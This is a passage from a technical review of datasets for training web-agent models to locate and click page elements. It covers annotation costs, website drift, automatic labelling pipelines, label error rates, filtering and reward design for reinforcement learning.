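| Mind2Web, one task | $0.80 | About 5 minutes, judging by the hourly rate | $0.11 |
| GUIAct, one multi-step task | 5 renminbi | About 5 minutes | $0.09 |
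| WebLINX, one session | $2.58 | Not given | $0.18 |
| GUIAct, checking one automatic label | 0.6 renminbi | About 40 seconds | $0.08 |

At the published rates, recording every session in the first three rows cost only about $12,000 in total. Labelling by hand becomes expensive only at the scale of the automatic datasets, where 140 million records at ten cents each would cost $14 million. *GUICrafter* (2026) calls annotating exact positions and multi-step actions highly labor-intensive, which is fair at that scale but less so for a dataset the size of WebChain.

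The amount paid for recording excludes much of the work, however. Deng and colleagues checked all 2,411 Mind2Web tasks themselves, discarding 61, rewriting the descriptions of 390 and removing unnecessary steps from 187. Chen and colleagues found that only about 55% of a sample of GPT-4V's labels were correct, and an annotation company spent two months raising that to 92%. Their multi-step sessions took four months to collect, although the paid work comes to about 475 hours, or twelve weeks for one full-time person. Organising and reviewing the work probably delayed collection more than recording did.

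Aligning the parts of each record also takes work. The browser function Lù and colleagues used could take only one screenshot every half second, so some screenshots lagged behind the actions. They corrected these using a video of the session. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes matching Mind2Web's page code to its screenshots, after which people had to confirm that the target elements were visible.

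A better annotation tool can save a lot of time. WebChain's sessions averaged 1.07 minutes, or about six seconds per step, compared with nearly 40 seconds per step for Mind2Web. Mind2Web's tool blocked each click until the worker had confirmed the element and chosen an operation, whereas WebChain's tool recorded people as they worked. WebChain contains about 570 hours of recorded browsing in total, which probably excludes the time annotators spent learning the sites and on failed attempts. The paper does not report what annotators were paid.

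### Logins, bot checks and privacy

Fan and colleagues argue that automatic collection misses the most valuable tasks because programs get stuck at bot detection, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) and login pages. Recent tests of agents on live websites support the point about bot detection. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 of the 643 tasks in one set because they were outdated or impossible for any agent to complete from the researchers' network, and 20 of the 300 in another because nine websites blocked that network. Bot checks became more frequent as one address sent more requests, so the researchers waited two minutes between visits to the same site. A program collecting training data at scale would face the same checks.

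Human annotators only partly solve this problem. Deng and colleagues chose only websites that worked with their recording tool, and their annotators cleared CAPTCHAs and pop-ups before recording began. Their dataset therefore leaves out the most heavily protected sites and most of the pop-ups that make real pages harder to use.

Privacy limits what annotators can record even on sites they can reach. Deng and colleagues gave workers anonymous accounts and told them not to enter personal information. For actions with real consequences, such as booking an appointment, workers could record a click that the tool did not carry out. On the shopping site, a worker could record a click on "Place order", but the confirmation page would not appear in the data.

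WebChain is meant to fill this gap, and Fan and colleagues name banking and checkout as tasks that programs miss. They don't report how many of their sessions involved a login, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Their ethics statement mentions redaction and review without giving details. Redaction is harder for aligned records than for plain screenshots because a customer's name may appear in the screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree, and a reviewer has to remove it from all three.

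### Pages that change

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, measured how quickly old records stop matching live websites. About a year after Mind2Web's release, they checked 780 of its tasks and found that 96 (12%) no longer applied. They had already excluded tasks that mention particular dates or times, so the share of outdated tasks across the whole dataset was probably larger. They dropped another 142 tasks, mostly for ambiguity, and the remaining 542 became a test called Mind2Web-Live.

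Selectors are especially fragile. If the shop changes the ID of its product list, the selector `#products li:nth-child(12) button` matches nothing. If the shop adds a product at the top of the list, the selector matches the button of whichever product is now twelfth. A price change can also make a different kettle the second-cheapest, so that the intent no longer matches the recorded button.

For this reason, Pan and colleagues preferred to check an agent's progress by the page's URL, and used selectors only where the URL did not change. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced a newer live-website test, argues that Mind2Web-Live is still vulnerable to changes in the sites. Pan and colleagues had to repair 18 tasks in three months, and each repair took about half the human work of the original annotation. That is 3.3% of the tasks, or about 13% a year, close to the loss they had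 found in Mind2Web.

Website changes harm training data less than tests, because a saved screenshot, its DOM and its boxes still match each other. But data that nobody saved can't be collected later, because a new visit would show a different page. Researchers could later pair Mind2Web's pages with screenshots only because Deng and colleagues had kept the full recordings.

Old pages may also become less useful as examples. MindAct, a model that Deng and colleagues trained on Mind2Web, chose the right action in 44.3% of steps on saved pages, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. When Pan and colleagues compared the models on live sites in 2024, MindAct completed 25.5% of the required steps and GPT-4 completed 41.1%. This reversal is weak evidence that the training data had aged, because the live comparison covered only 40 tasks and the two tests are scored differently. The test on saved pages counts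 a valid alternative route as wrong.

### Data that companies keep

Companies have collected far more data than they have released. *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (Andreux, Baldas Skuk et al., 2025) describes the training data for Holo1, a family of models from the AI developer H Company. The data includes 89 million clicks from 4 million web pages, with each click paired with an intent. Some intents are just the element's text. Others, such as "open user settings", require an understanding of what the element does, and other AI models wrote these. Software took the positions from the pages' code.

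That is about 280 times the number of steps in WebChain, though the records come from single pages, not from sessions in which a person completed a task. Andreux and colleagues describe their grounding data as mainly proprietary. They released the models' weights and a test of 1,639 screenshots, some from people's everyday browsing.

Fan and colleagues say they released WebChain partly because outsiders cannot reproduce results that rely on private data. Private data also weakens the claim that scarcity explains the errors of vision-language models in general, because a count of public datasets does not show how much intent-labelled data the developers of the strongest models have used. The shortage is clearest for university researchers and others who depend on public datasets.

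## Can the missing annotations be generated automatically?

Boxes and DOM elements are easy to extract from web pages automatically, but user intents are harder to generate. Most automatically generated datasets still contain only descriptions of elements, though a few recent ones come close to what a user would ask for.

### From a web address to a box

The usual method has five steps:

1. Software opens a page in a browser and takes a screenshot.
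2. A script reads the DOM or the accessibility tree and lists the elements on the page.
3. Filters remove elements that a user could not see or use.
4. The script copies each remaining element's box from the browser's layout.
5. A template or a language model writes an instruction for each box.

*Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision* (Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of the first four steps. Its software, Webshot, produced the ScreenParse dataset from a million web addresses of shops, news sites, blogs and other pages. Webshot opens each page in a 1440 by 900 pixel window with animations off and waits 800 milliseconds after loading. According to the appendix, it then captures only what is visible without scrolling, although the main text describes full-page screenshots. It lists the elements inside the window, including those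 in iframes, and records which element contains which.

The raw list is full of clutter, because developers wrap page content in invisible containers. Webshot removes:

- boxes without width or height, and boxes almost entirely outside the window
- boxes smaller than 4 square pixels, unless the element is an important interactive type
- boxes that cover more than half of the window, except images
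- near-duplicates, meaning boxes that overlap with an IoU above 0.95, of which it prefers to keep the interactive one

On the shopping page, a container exactly the size of an "Add" button would be removed and the button kept. A container one pixel larger on every side would remain, since its IoU with the button is 2,816/3,060, or about 0.92. A later clean-up lowers the threshold to 0.65 but compares only elements of the same type, so the container would still remain if it were labeled as a different type from the button.

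Developers also use HTML inconsistently. One shop codes its "Add" button as a button, another as a link, and a third as a plain box with a script attached. Webshot therefore has a second step, in which Qwen3-VL-8B receives the screenshot, a crop of the element and a short extract of its code. The model is prompted to assign the element one of 55 types, such as "Button" or "Search Field", based more on what it does than on how it looks.

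The same model then judges each page with all the boxes drawn on it. Missing elements count for about 40% of the score, boxes around nothing for 25%, duplicates for 20% and loose or shifted boxes for 15%. Webshot drops pages that score below 70 out of 100, so a page that lost every point for loose or shifted boxes but no others would score 85 and be kept.

ScreenParse has 771,458 screenshots and 21.1 million elements, each with a box, a type and any visible text. It averages about 27 elements per screenshot, compared with about 200 on the shopping page. Crowded pages may be rare in the dataset, and the judging step may make them rarer, since a page with more elements has more chances of a missing or duplicated box. Gurbuz and colleagues had people check some samples to set the thresholds, but they give no error rate for the finished labels. They acknowledge that advertisements, overlays and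 rendering faults still cause some errors.

### Millions of descriptions

ScreenParse has no instructions, so it stops before the fifth step. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) carried out that step on a large scale. Its screenshots come from runs in which a language model completed tasks on real websites, so they should include open menus and half-filled forms as well as home pages. The queries cover every clickable element in the accessibility tree and are based on the element's name and role. A template generated 3.4 million of them and GPT-5 generated 3.8 million.

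Software generates the correct answer to each query by picking a random point inside the element's box, using a bell-shaped distribution around the centre that is cut off at the edges. A model trained on such points should learn that it can click anywhere on a button. If every point were at the exact centre, the model would learn that only one pixel is right.

*Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the UGround data, whose first version appeared in 2024. They opened pages from Common Crawl at many window sizes, about a third of them phone-shaped, and captured up to three parts of each long page.

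In their main set, about 44% of the descriptions use the element's own visible text. For about 11%, a vision-language model described the element from a cropped image and its HTML attributes, and a second model shortened the result. Hand-written rules then added positions to some descriptions, such as the neighbours on either side or the heading above. The researchers also capped common labels at 1,000 examples each, because "Next" alone occurred 13,000 times.

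H Company's crawl for Holo1 is about ten times as large as UGround's main set, with about 22 clicks per page. Andreux and colleagues also added their own pages with calendars, tables and icons, which existing models often got wrong. They do not announce a release of the crawl or the added pages in their paper. Gupta and colleagues list all their data as open.

### Forty boxes, no usable instruction

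These pipelines can correctly box all forty "Add" buttons, but no method in the table produces an instruction that leads to the second-cheapest kettle.

| Method | What it would record for the forty buttons | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Webshot | Forty boxes with the type "Button" and the text "Add" | No instructions |
| MolmoWeb's templates | Forty queries like "the Add button", each with a different point | One instruction with forty answers |
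| UGround's main set | Nothing | The software removes elements whose text appears elsewhere on the page |

A model can learn from contradictory records what an "Add" button looks like, but not which one to click. If the same screenshot and instruction are paired with forty different buttons equally often, the model minimizes its loss by giving each button a probability of 1/40. Its average training loss on the choice of button cannot fall below ln 40, about 3.7, however long it trains.

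Gou and colleagues avoid the contradiction by removing repeated text, but this also removes examples that would give a model practice in telling identical buttons apart. The rule would remove the repeated "Add" buttons but keep the heart icons, because it applies only to elements with visible text. A heart could get a description such as "the heart button below the copper kettle". But the software adds positions to only some descriptions, chosen at random, so some hearts would be described only as "hollow heart", which would fit forty places.

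Newer pipelines give the language model more of the page. To build the ScreenRef dataset, *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) supplied the context surrounding each element and asked for three kinds of instruction, based on text, appearance or position. A position can include a named container, such as "the Add button in the copper kettle's entry". Including the product's name could give all forty buttons an unambiguous description. However, a user may ask for the second-cheapest kettle without saying that it is the copper one.

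### Wrong boxes and wrong names

The boxes can also be wrong. When a link wraps onto a second line, the browser can return one rectangle for the whole link. If the link starts near the right end of one line and ends near the left end of the next, that rectangle covers both lines, and its centre falls on ordinary text. Clicking there does nothing, and MolmoWeb's random points would cluster there too.

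Covered elements cause another error. If a cookie banner covers the second row of products, the DOM still lists the eight "Add" buttons underneath, with correct sizes and positions. Filters for hidden or off-screen elements can miss these buttons, because they are neither. A browser can report which element is on top at a given point, which would catch most such cases. For a smaller set of 408,000 elements, Gou and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o whether it could see each element. They marked the element with a red box and an arrow, because with a box alone GPT-4o often invented descriptions, particularly of nearby elements.

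Names in the page's code can be missing or useless. Gou and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, which found accessibility errors on 95.9% of the top million home pages. Typical errors were images without text and form fields without labels. If the shop's developers gave the heart icon no name, a template that relies on the name and role can use only the role, "button".

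A language model can also write a description that fits several elements. *Fara-1.5* (2026) gives an example from Jedi, a public dataset, in which a table cell is described as displaying "a specific metric value", which is true of every number in the table.

The collections also contain too many easy targets. *UI-E2I-Synth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 9% of the elements sampled from *SeeClick*'s web data were icons or other elements without text. It also measures each element's size as the square root of its area divided by the square root of the screen's area. The heart's ratio is about 0.011. Only 11% of the sampled *SeeClick* targets had a ratio below 0.02, compared with 37% in the paper's own web data.

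### How many labels are wrong?

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed error count. They generated 1,987 items with their own pipeline, then checked every box and instruction by hand. They counted a box as seriously wrong if it enclosed no interactive element, and an instruction as seriously wrong if it did not relate to any element.

| Source of the figure | Data checked | Screens | Errors |
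|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,987 generated items | Web, Windows, Android | Boxes: 9.7% serious, 24.1% slight. Instructions: 17.3% serious, 7.9% slight |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse* | Six public datasets, including UGround and *SeeClick* | Phone, web, desktop | Nearly 40% of items with substantial noise |
| *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) | Public grounding datasets | Not specified | About 23.3% of instructions flawed |
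| *WinDeskGround* (2026) | 100 generated items | Windows on a desktop | 15% of instructions rejected, 1% of locations wrong |
| *Fara-1.5* | Some parts of Jedi | Not specified | 7 in 10 targets in the wrong place |

Liu and colleagues discarded 510 of their 1,987 items (26%) because of serious errors. They had sampled every type of element equally, so checkboxes and dropdowns, which are harder to describe, made up a larger share than in ordinary data. The rate of serious errors may be lower for a plain crawl.

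The other figures are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at nearly 40%. Zhou and colleagues also cite the 23.3% figure and call it consistent with their own findings, but both papers took it from an earlier work, UI-Ins, so it counts only once. The figure from *Fara-1.5* covers the worst parts of one dataset. None of the counts covers web pages alone. Together they suggest that between a tenth and two fifths of automatic labels have a real fault, a range too wide to summarize with a single rate.

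Errors are also more common on difficult screens. *WinDeskGround* sorts its generated items into five levels of difficulty, and the table shows the results of checking them.

| Difficulty | Correct box | More than one valid target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 99.0% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 91.6% | 11.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 79.6% | 15.4% |

These are desktop screens with several windows that can overlap. Web pages have fewer overlapping windows, but menus, banners and pop-ups can also cover other elements. If the pattern carries over to web pages, automatic labels are least reliable on the crowded pages where models make the most mistakes.

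### Cleaning the labels

Researchers clean automatic labels by checking them with another program, with another model or by hand. Xie and colleagues do the first two. A detector finds elements in the screenshot without using the page's code, and the software drops any box whose IoU with the detector's box is below 0.5. One model writes the instructions, and a second model checks each one against the full screenshot and a crop of the target.

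Because IoU is stricter for small elements, the detector's box can be off horizontally by up to 29 pixels for the "Add" button but only 5 for the heart. A slightly inaccurate detector would therefore remove many correct heart labels but few correct "Add" labels.

*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) uses a blunter filter that discards every target covering less than 1% of the image. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 1% is 144 by 144 pixels, so the rule would remove all forty "Add" buttons and forty hearts. It probably removes some faulty labels, since a few pixels of error matter more on a small box, but it also removes the targets that models most need to practise.

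Checking labels with another model has a similar weakness. When the checking model's answer differs from a label, either the label is wrong or the item is too hard for the model. Removing every such item leaves a clean set, but only of items that the checking model could already solve.

Keeping only the hard items creates the opposite problem, because it concentrates the mislabelled ones. If 20% of labels are wrong, and a model misses all of those items plus a fifth of the correctly labelled ones, it misses 36 of every 100 items, and 20 of those 36 (56%) are mislabelled. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025) selects hard examples from 4.8 million automatic records and then has to filter them again for misaligned boxes and ambiguous wording.

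One way to tell mislabelled samples from hard ones is to measure difficulty separately. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes giving each sample a pass rate and having a language model grade the request's complexity, from locating an element to working out what the user intends. A simple request that models keep failing is probably mislabelled, while a complex one may just be hard. The report warns that adding more uncleaned data often amplifies the errors instead of improving the model.

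Checking by hand avoids these biases but isn't automatic. Zhang and colleagues started with 1.66 million public records, removed redundant and very easy ones, and sampled 300,000 of the rest. People then realigned boxes, rewrote vague instructions and deleted what they couldn't repair. This left 111,000 records, about 7% of the original number. Chen and colleagues similarly had an annotation company check GPT-4V's labels for GUICourse. Annotators corrected wrong element numbers and action names but deleted records in which all the boxes had shifted or the instruction made no sense.

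### From description to intent

Cleaning can make a description accurate, but it cannot add the user's reason for clicking. How much this matters depends on the agent's design. Gou and colleagues use GPT-4o to describe the next element to click and UGround to locate it. UGround needs only descriptions for training, because GPT-4o has to turn a request for "the second-cheapest kettle" into "the Add button below the copper kettle".

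Gou and colleagues examined 60 of this agent's failures on saved pages from Mind2Web. Excluding those caused by faulty annotations, UGround had put the point in the wrong place in only 8.7%. GPT-4o had caused the rest, most often by describing the wrong element. More descriptions would not fix most of the failures in that test, though the share may be different now because planning models have improved a great deal since then.

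Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate user requests. When they asked it directly for a user's instruction, it tended to write like an assistant, as in "Fill your details in the input field", so they split the job into steps. GPT-4o first wrote descriptions of each element, including some that avoided its visible text. It then generated a hypothetical user, an action and any text the user would type, and combined these with the description into a short request, such as "Enter 'Gangsta-Groove' in the search bar". Their full dataset has 9.9 million instructions.

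*MAI-UI Technical Report* describes a similar approach, with instructions written from four points of view: appearance, function, location and intent. In both methods, the model starts from one element and writes a request that might lead someone to use it. For an "Add" button, it would normally write "Put the copper kettle in my basket". To write "add the second-cheapest kettle", it would also have to compare the prices of all the kettles on the page. A mistake would pair a correct box with a request that doesn't match it, and checking the request would mean comparing the prices again.

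Tutorial videos are another source, since the narrator often explains each step. Xie and colleagues took more than half of ScreenRef from such videos, using GPT-5.5 to identify actions from the frames and the transcript. But they had it describe each element only by its visible label, icon or function, so any reason the narrator gave may be lost again. A video has no DOM to take the element's box from, so one vision-language model predicts the location, and a second takes over when the first model's confidence is low.

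### Agents that record their own clicks

An agent carrying out a task can supply the intent that a crawl lacks. Gupta and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a task and the accessibility tree, in which each interactive element has a number. The model chose an element by its number, and software converted the choice to screen coordinates and saved a screenshot. At each click, the software has the task, the element and its location, which are the parts of an aligned annotation. The saved action keeps only the coordinates, so complete records would also need to include the element and its bounding box.

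This method produced about 105,000 sessions with 1.2 million steps, nearly four times as many steps as WebChain. Gupta and colleagues also recorded 36,000 sessions by people, with 623,000 steps. All of the project's sessions together come from about 2,600 domains, far fewer than the crawls cover.

In about a third of the automatic sessions, one model sets an immediate subgoal, a second acts on it and a third checks the result. A subgoal such as "open the kettles category" gives the purpose of a single click, whereas a recording of a person usually has only one goal for the whole session. Many tasks come in three wordings, from precise steps to a bare request such as "Find Lavazza coffee for pickup at walgreens".

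A language model checks whether each session completed its task, and only successful sessions are kept. Because the check covers the whole session, one with a wrong click that was later corrected can still pass. The filter also favours tasks that are easy for the agent. The same kind of agent completed 85.6% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on popular websites, but 55.3% in DeepShop, a set of demanding shopping tasks. Tasks like choosing the second-cheapest kettle are therefore likely to be rarer in the finished data than in the original list.

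Gupta and colleagues also reversed the order and wrote the request last. Software mapped the links of 500 popular websites and followed paths through them without using a language model, then a model wrote a request that each path would satisfy. Every request is possible because the software has already carried it out. But these 16,000 sessions contain only link-following, so they could include reaching the kettles page but not pressing "Add".

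### Pages built to label themselves

Researchers who write their own website can include whatever the labels need in its code. *WinDOM* (2026) uses a copy of Windows 11 that runs in a browser, so every icon and menu item is a DOM element with an exact bounding box. The developers' code also names the action each control triggers. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a short instruction from that name, the element's role and a crop of the screenshot.

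In a shop built this way, the software would have every price. It could sort the kettles, take the second one and write "add the second-cheapest kettle to the basket" next to the right box, without a model reading the page. Changing the prices would give a new correct answer on the same layout, and removing the kettles would make the request impossible, so the agent should decline it. Pipelines that start from existing elements never produce such requests. Xie and colleagues had to create theirs by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, which tends to make the mismatch obvious.

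Andreux and colleagues' calendar pages follow the same principle, with intents written for each calendar. The weakness of built pages is that they vary little. *WinDOM* changes the window size, wallpaper and arrangement of applications, with six layout templates per scene, but real shops differ in ways that a template's author has not thought of.

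## Does more grounding data make clicks more accurate?

Adding grounding annotations often raises hit rates, but the gain depends less on the number of examples than on what they contain and how the model learns from them.

Researchers usually train an existing model further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the annotated answer token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each instruction, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The simplest rule is hit-or-miss, which gives 1 for a point inside the correct box and 0 for any other.

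### Training on WebChain

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on WebChain with reinforcement learning and tried two additions to the basic training method for grounding. Densification adds instructions for interactive elements on the screen other than the one a person clicked. A reasoning prompt tells the model to think about the element's attributes before it writes coordinates. Each addition raised accuracy on test steps held back from the dataset, and both together raised it most, though they don't give the size of the gains in the text.

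Densification is evidence that more grounding data helps on web pages, but it adds a kind of record that is already plentiful. These records are labels taken from the page's code, and they don't include an intent.

Fan and colleagues also found that the success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters rose as they trained it on more steps from human sessions, from 4,000 to 20,000 and then about 150,000. The test was of planning, though a click still had to land in the correct box to count. Better grounding may therefore account for some of the rise, but the test can't separate it from better choices of action. They report no similar results for grounding alone.

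Grounding and planning did not always improve together. Models that had learned grounding with the reasoning prompt did worse at planning after further training than models that had learned it without the prompt. Grounding training still helped planning overall, raising the small model's planning success from 60.3% to 63.2%.

### Three thousand examples

Fan and colleagues compare their models with those in *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used only 3,000 training examples from phones, desktops and the web. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-VL and tested on OmniAct-Web, a public set of web tasks. The table gives the share of clicks that landed in the correct box.

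| Further training | Examples | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Supervised, Luo and colleagues | 3,000 | 56.9% | 73.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues | 3,000 | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| WebChain, planning only | Up to about 150,000 | 71.3% | 73.9% |
| WebChain, with grounding and written reasoning added | More | 73.8% | 78.9% |

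The larger WebChain model leads by 1.6 points, but only after grounding training, and the smaller one trails by 1.3. On GUI-Act-Web, another public web test, WebChain leads by a little over two points at both sizes. These gaps are no larger than the 2.6-point change that a different random seed produced in experiments by Yuan and colleagues. WebChain should also have an advantage on these tests, because all its data comes from websites. If its annotations were what other models lacked, a model trained on up to fifty times as many examples should lead by more.

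In the rows for Luo and colleagues, the data is the same but the training method differs. At the smaller size, supervised training added 10 points and reinforcement learning added 28. The comparison isn't quite even, because the supervised model went through the examples once and the reinforcement learning model went through them nine times.

Luo and colleagues started with about 14 million examples to get their 3,000. Nearly all were simple instructions for a single element or action, and about 30,000 gave only an overall goal. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered each example ten times, and the researchers discarded those it always or never got right. That left 140,000 simple instructions and 1,500 goal-based examples. They kept all the goal-based examples and sampled 1,500 of the simple instructions to match. The supply of goal-based examples therefore limited the size of the dataset, which supports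 a narrower version of the scarcity claim, that examples tied to a person's goal are scarce even though simple instructions are plentiful.

Filtering also helped. Training on unfiltered examples took much longer and levelled off at a lower reward. Other developers also discard much of their data. *GoClick* (2026) describes cutting 6.8 million examples to 3.8 million, and the filter in *GUI-Spotlight* kept about half of the public UGround data.

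### Icons gain more than text

The best evidence that quantity matters comes from *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the OSWorld-G test and a training set called Jedi. Jedi has 4 million examples of icons, components and layouts. The icons come from code repositories, websites and program files. The components, such as sliders, come from web code that a language model adapted and a browser rendered. The layouts come from design templates and real applications. Language models then wrote descriptions of what each element looks like and does.

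Xie, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the larger sets supplied more variety without more training. Accuracy kept rising on both ScreenSpot-v2 and OSWorld-G, with no sign of levelling off. It rose more steadily when the model trained on all three kinds of data than when it trained on only one, in which case scores sometimes fell as the amount of data grew.

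OSWorld-G tests desktop software, but ScreenSpot-v2 reports web pages separately. The table compares models on ScreenSpot-v2's web items before and after training on three different datasets. In the third row, the starting model's web scores come from Xie, Deng and colleagues, because *GUI-G2* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does not give them. Both papers report the same overall score for that model, 88.8%.

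| Added data | Starting model | Text targets, before and after | Icon targets, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi, 4 million examples | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 88.0% to 88.5% | 71.4% to 83.7% |
| Jedi, 4 million examples | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% to 94.4% | 81.3% to 84.2% |
| Tang and colleagues, about 100,000 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% to 94.0% | 81.3% to 87.7% |
| Xie, Tian and colleagues, about 645,000 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.7% to 96.2% | 83.7% to 92.6% |

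Training barely changed accuracy on text, which the models could already match to the words in the instruction, but it added between 3 and 12 points on icons. The number of examples didn't predict the gain. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, 100,000 examples improved icon accuracy more than 4 million did. The methods also differed, so we can't tell from these rows whether the data or the method made the difference. The results do suggest that extra data is useful for icons on web pages, and the automatic datasets contain few of them. Only about 9% of the *SeeClick* targets that Liu and colleagues sampled were icons or other elements without text.

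Some kinds of data helped very little even in large amounts. Xie, Deng and colleagues added more than 2.6 million examples of impossible requests, made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. The trained models still declined only 4 of the 54 impossible requests in OSWorld-G. Training on such obvious mismatches probably does little to teach a model to decline a request to click a "Sort by price" menu on a shopping page that lacks one.

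Missing knowledge of the software can also look like poor grounding. Xie, Deng and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld-G instructions so that following them required no such knowledge. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Most models improved, and the small Jedi models caught up with UI-TARS-72B, a specialist model about ten times as large. These models could already locate many of the targets but lacked the knowledge to identify them from the original instructions. More bounding boxes would not supply that knowledge unless the accompanying instructions explained what the elements were for.

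### When 25,000 examples didn't help

The main evidence against the scarcity claim comes from the training experiments in *GUI-Perturbed*. *GUI-Perturbed* trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model that did worst on relational instructions, on saved web pages with the same kinds of alterations as in its test: new styles, smaller text and a 70% zoom. It also trained the model on 25,000 examples from five public datasets, to see whether real data worked better than altered pages.

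They used LoRA, a cheap form of supervised fine-tuning. It leaves the model's original weights W alone and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

The matrices B and A share the same small number, which is B's column count and A's row count. This number, the rank, was 8 here, so the number of values that training could adjust was only 0.042% of the model's parameter count.

| Further training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Average hit rate on unaltered pages |
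|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| 6,500 altered pages | 63.1% |
| 25,000 altered pages, one pass | 62.9% |
| 25,000 altered pages, three passes | 61.4% |
| 25,000 examples from public datasets, one pass | 62.9% |

The paper concludes that more data amplified the harm, but the drop from 63.3% to 62.9% is only about six answers out of 1,560 (four versions of the question for each of 390 steps). Elsewhere the paper reports 63.0% rather than 63.3% for the untrained model, so two measurements of the same model differ by nearly as much. Only the run with three passes over the training data scored noticeably lower, by about 30 answers, and the number of passes may explain that better than the number of examples.

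Accuracy fell more on some tests. After training on 25,000 examples, it fell by about 6 points on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2. On the zoomed-out web pages, with instructions that named the target, it fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. The model had seen zoomed-out pages in training, so this second drop is a failure of the training recipe.

This experiment is weak evidence about whether more data helps in general. The researchers tested one model with 7 billion parameters and one small correction, and they explicitly do not claim that training cannot fix these failures. The model had also already been trained on a lot of data. The published recipe for the original UI-TARS includes 18.4 million labelled elements, and if UI-TARS-1.5 used a similar number, another 25,000 would add about 0.14%. The experiment does not rule out a shortage of some other kind of data.

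GTA1-7B, which also started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is a more telling comparison. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on data from the same five public sources as the 25,000 examples. On the unaltered pages it averaged 79.3%, 16 points above the LoRA-trained model. The developers may have used more examples and changed more of the model's weights, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. But data from those public sources was evidently good enough to produce large gains, including on the relational instructions where UI-TARS-1.5 was weakest.

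### Credit for a near miss

Hit-or-miss scoring wastes some of the examples it is given. Luo and colleagues, like many others, compare each answer's reward r_i with the other answers to the same instruction:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model gives eight points for the second-cheapest kettle's "Add" button and two of them hit. The mean reward is 0.25, so each hit gets an A_i of about 1.7 and each miss about −0.6. If all eight miss, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the example, even if one of the points was a pixel away from the button. *FDC-Ground* (Zeng, Li and colleagues) drew 32 answers per instruction from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that for 22% of the instructions none was correct.

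Tang and colleagues replaced the hit-or-miss rule with a bell-shaped one. Their model predicts a box, and its centre serves as the click. With d_x and d_y for the horizontal and vertical distances between the predicted centre and the correct one, the first part of the reward is

R_point = exp(−½ [(d_x/σ_x)² + (d_y/σ_y)²])

The spread depends on the size of the target, with σ_x half its width and σ_y half its height, so a small icon requires closer aim than a large button. A second part, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the predicted box overlaps the correct one when both are treated as bell-shaped distributions. The table applies the rule to the "Add" button, assuming the predicted boxes are the right size.

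| Centre of the predicted box | Hit-or-miss reward | Bell-shaped reward, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (845, 478), on the button | 1 | 1.98 |
| (845, 501), five pixels below it | 0 | 1.22 |
| (1080, 480), on the next product's button | 0 | 0.02 |

The new rule gives the near miss more than half of the full reward and the wrong button almost nothing, so it teaches aim much better than it teaches which button to choose. A model that picks the wrong kettle every time gets about 0.02 per answer and has little to learn from.

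Trained on the same 100,000 or so examples, the model scored 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 with the bell-shaped reward and 87.4% with the best hit-or-miss rule. On the web items, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.0% for text and from 79.8% to 87.7% for icons. The model had scored 88.8% overall before this training, so the examples added 4.5 points with the bell-shaped reward but made the model slightly worse with the hit-or-miss rule.

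The smooth shape improved the score only when its spread scaled with the target's size. When Tang and colleagues used the same spread for every element, the score was 87.8%, about the same as with hit-or-miss.

They may also have underrated the simple rule. Xie, Tian and colleagues used plain hit-or-miss rewards in the last stage of training GroundGUI-8B, which scored 95.2% on the same test. They dealt with the wasted examples differently, by adding an earlier stage in which the model learns to match the digit probabilities of a frozen copy that sees the screenshot with the correct box highlighted. The loss gives a hundreds digit three times the weight of a units digit, because a mistake in the hundreds digit moves the click much further. Together the two stages used 12,000 examples, after ordinary supervised training on the full ScreenRef dataset.

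### Twenty thousand examples and a second look

In *ReGUIDE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to show that a model could learn grounding from far less data. They used 20,000 random examples from UGround, about 0.2% of the 10 million they count in the full set. All of UGround's screenshots are web pages. The model first practised writing its reasoning and a point, and was rewarded according to whether the point hit the target. It then learned to give matching answers for a full screenshot and a random crop of it, much like the zoom consistency loss. To choose a click, the trained model samples 16 answers for the full screenshot, crops around the place where they cluster, samples 16 more and clicks where the answers are densest.

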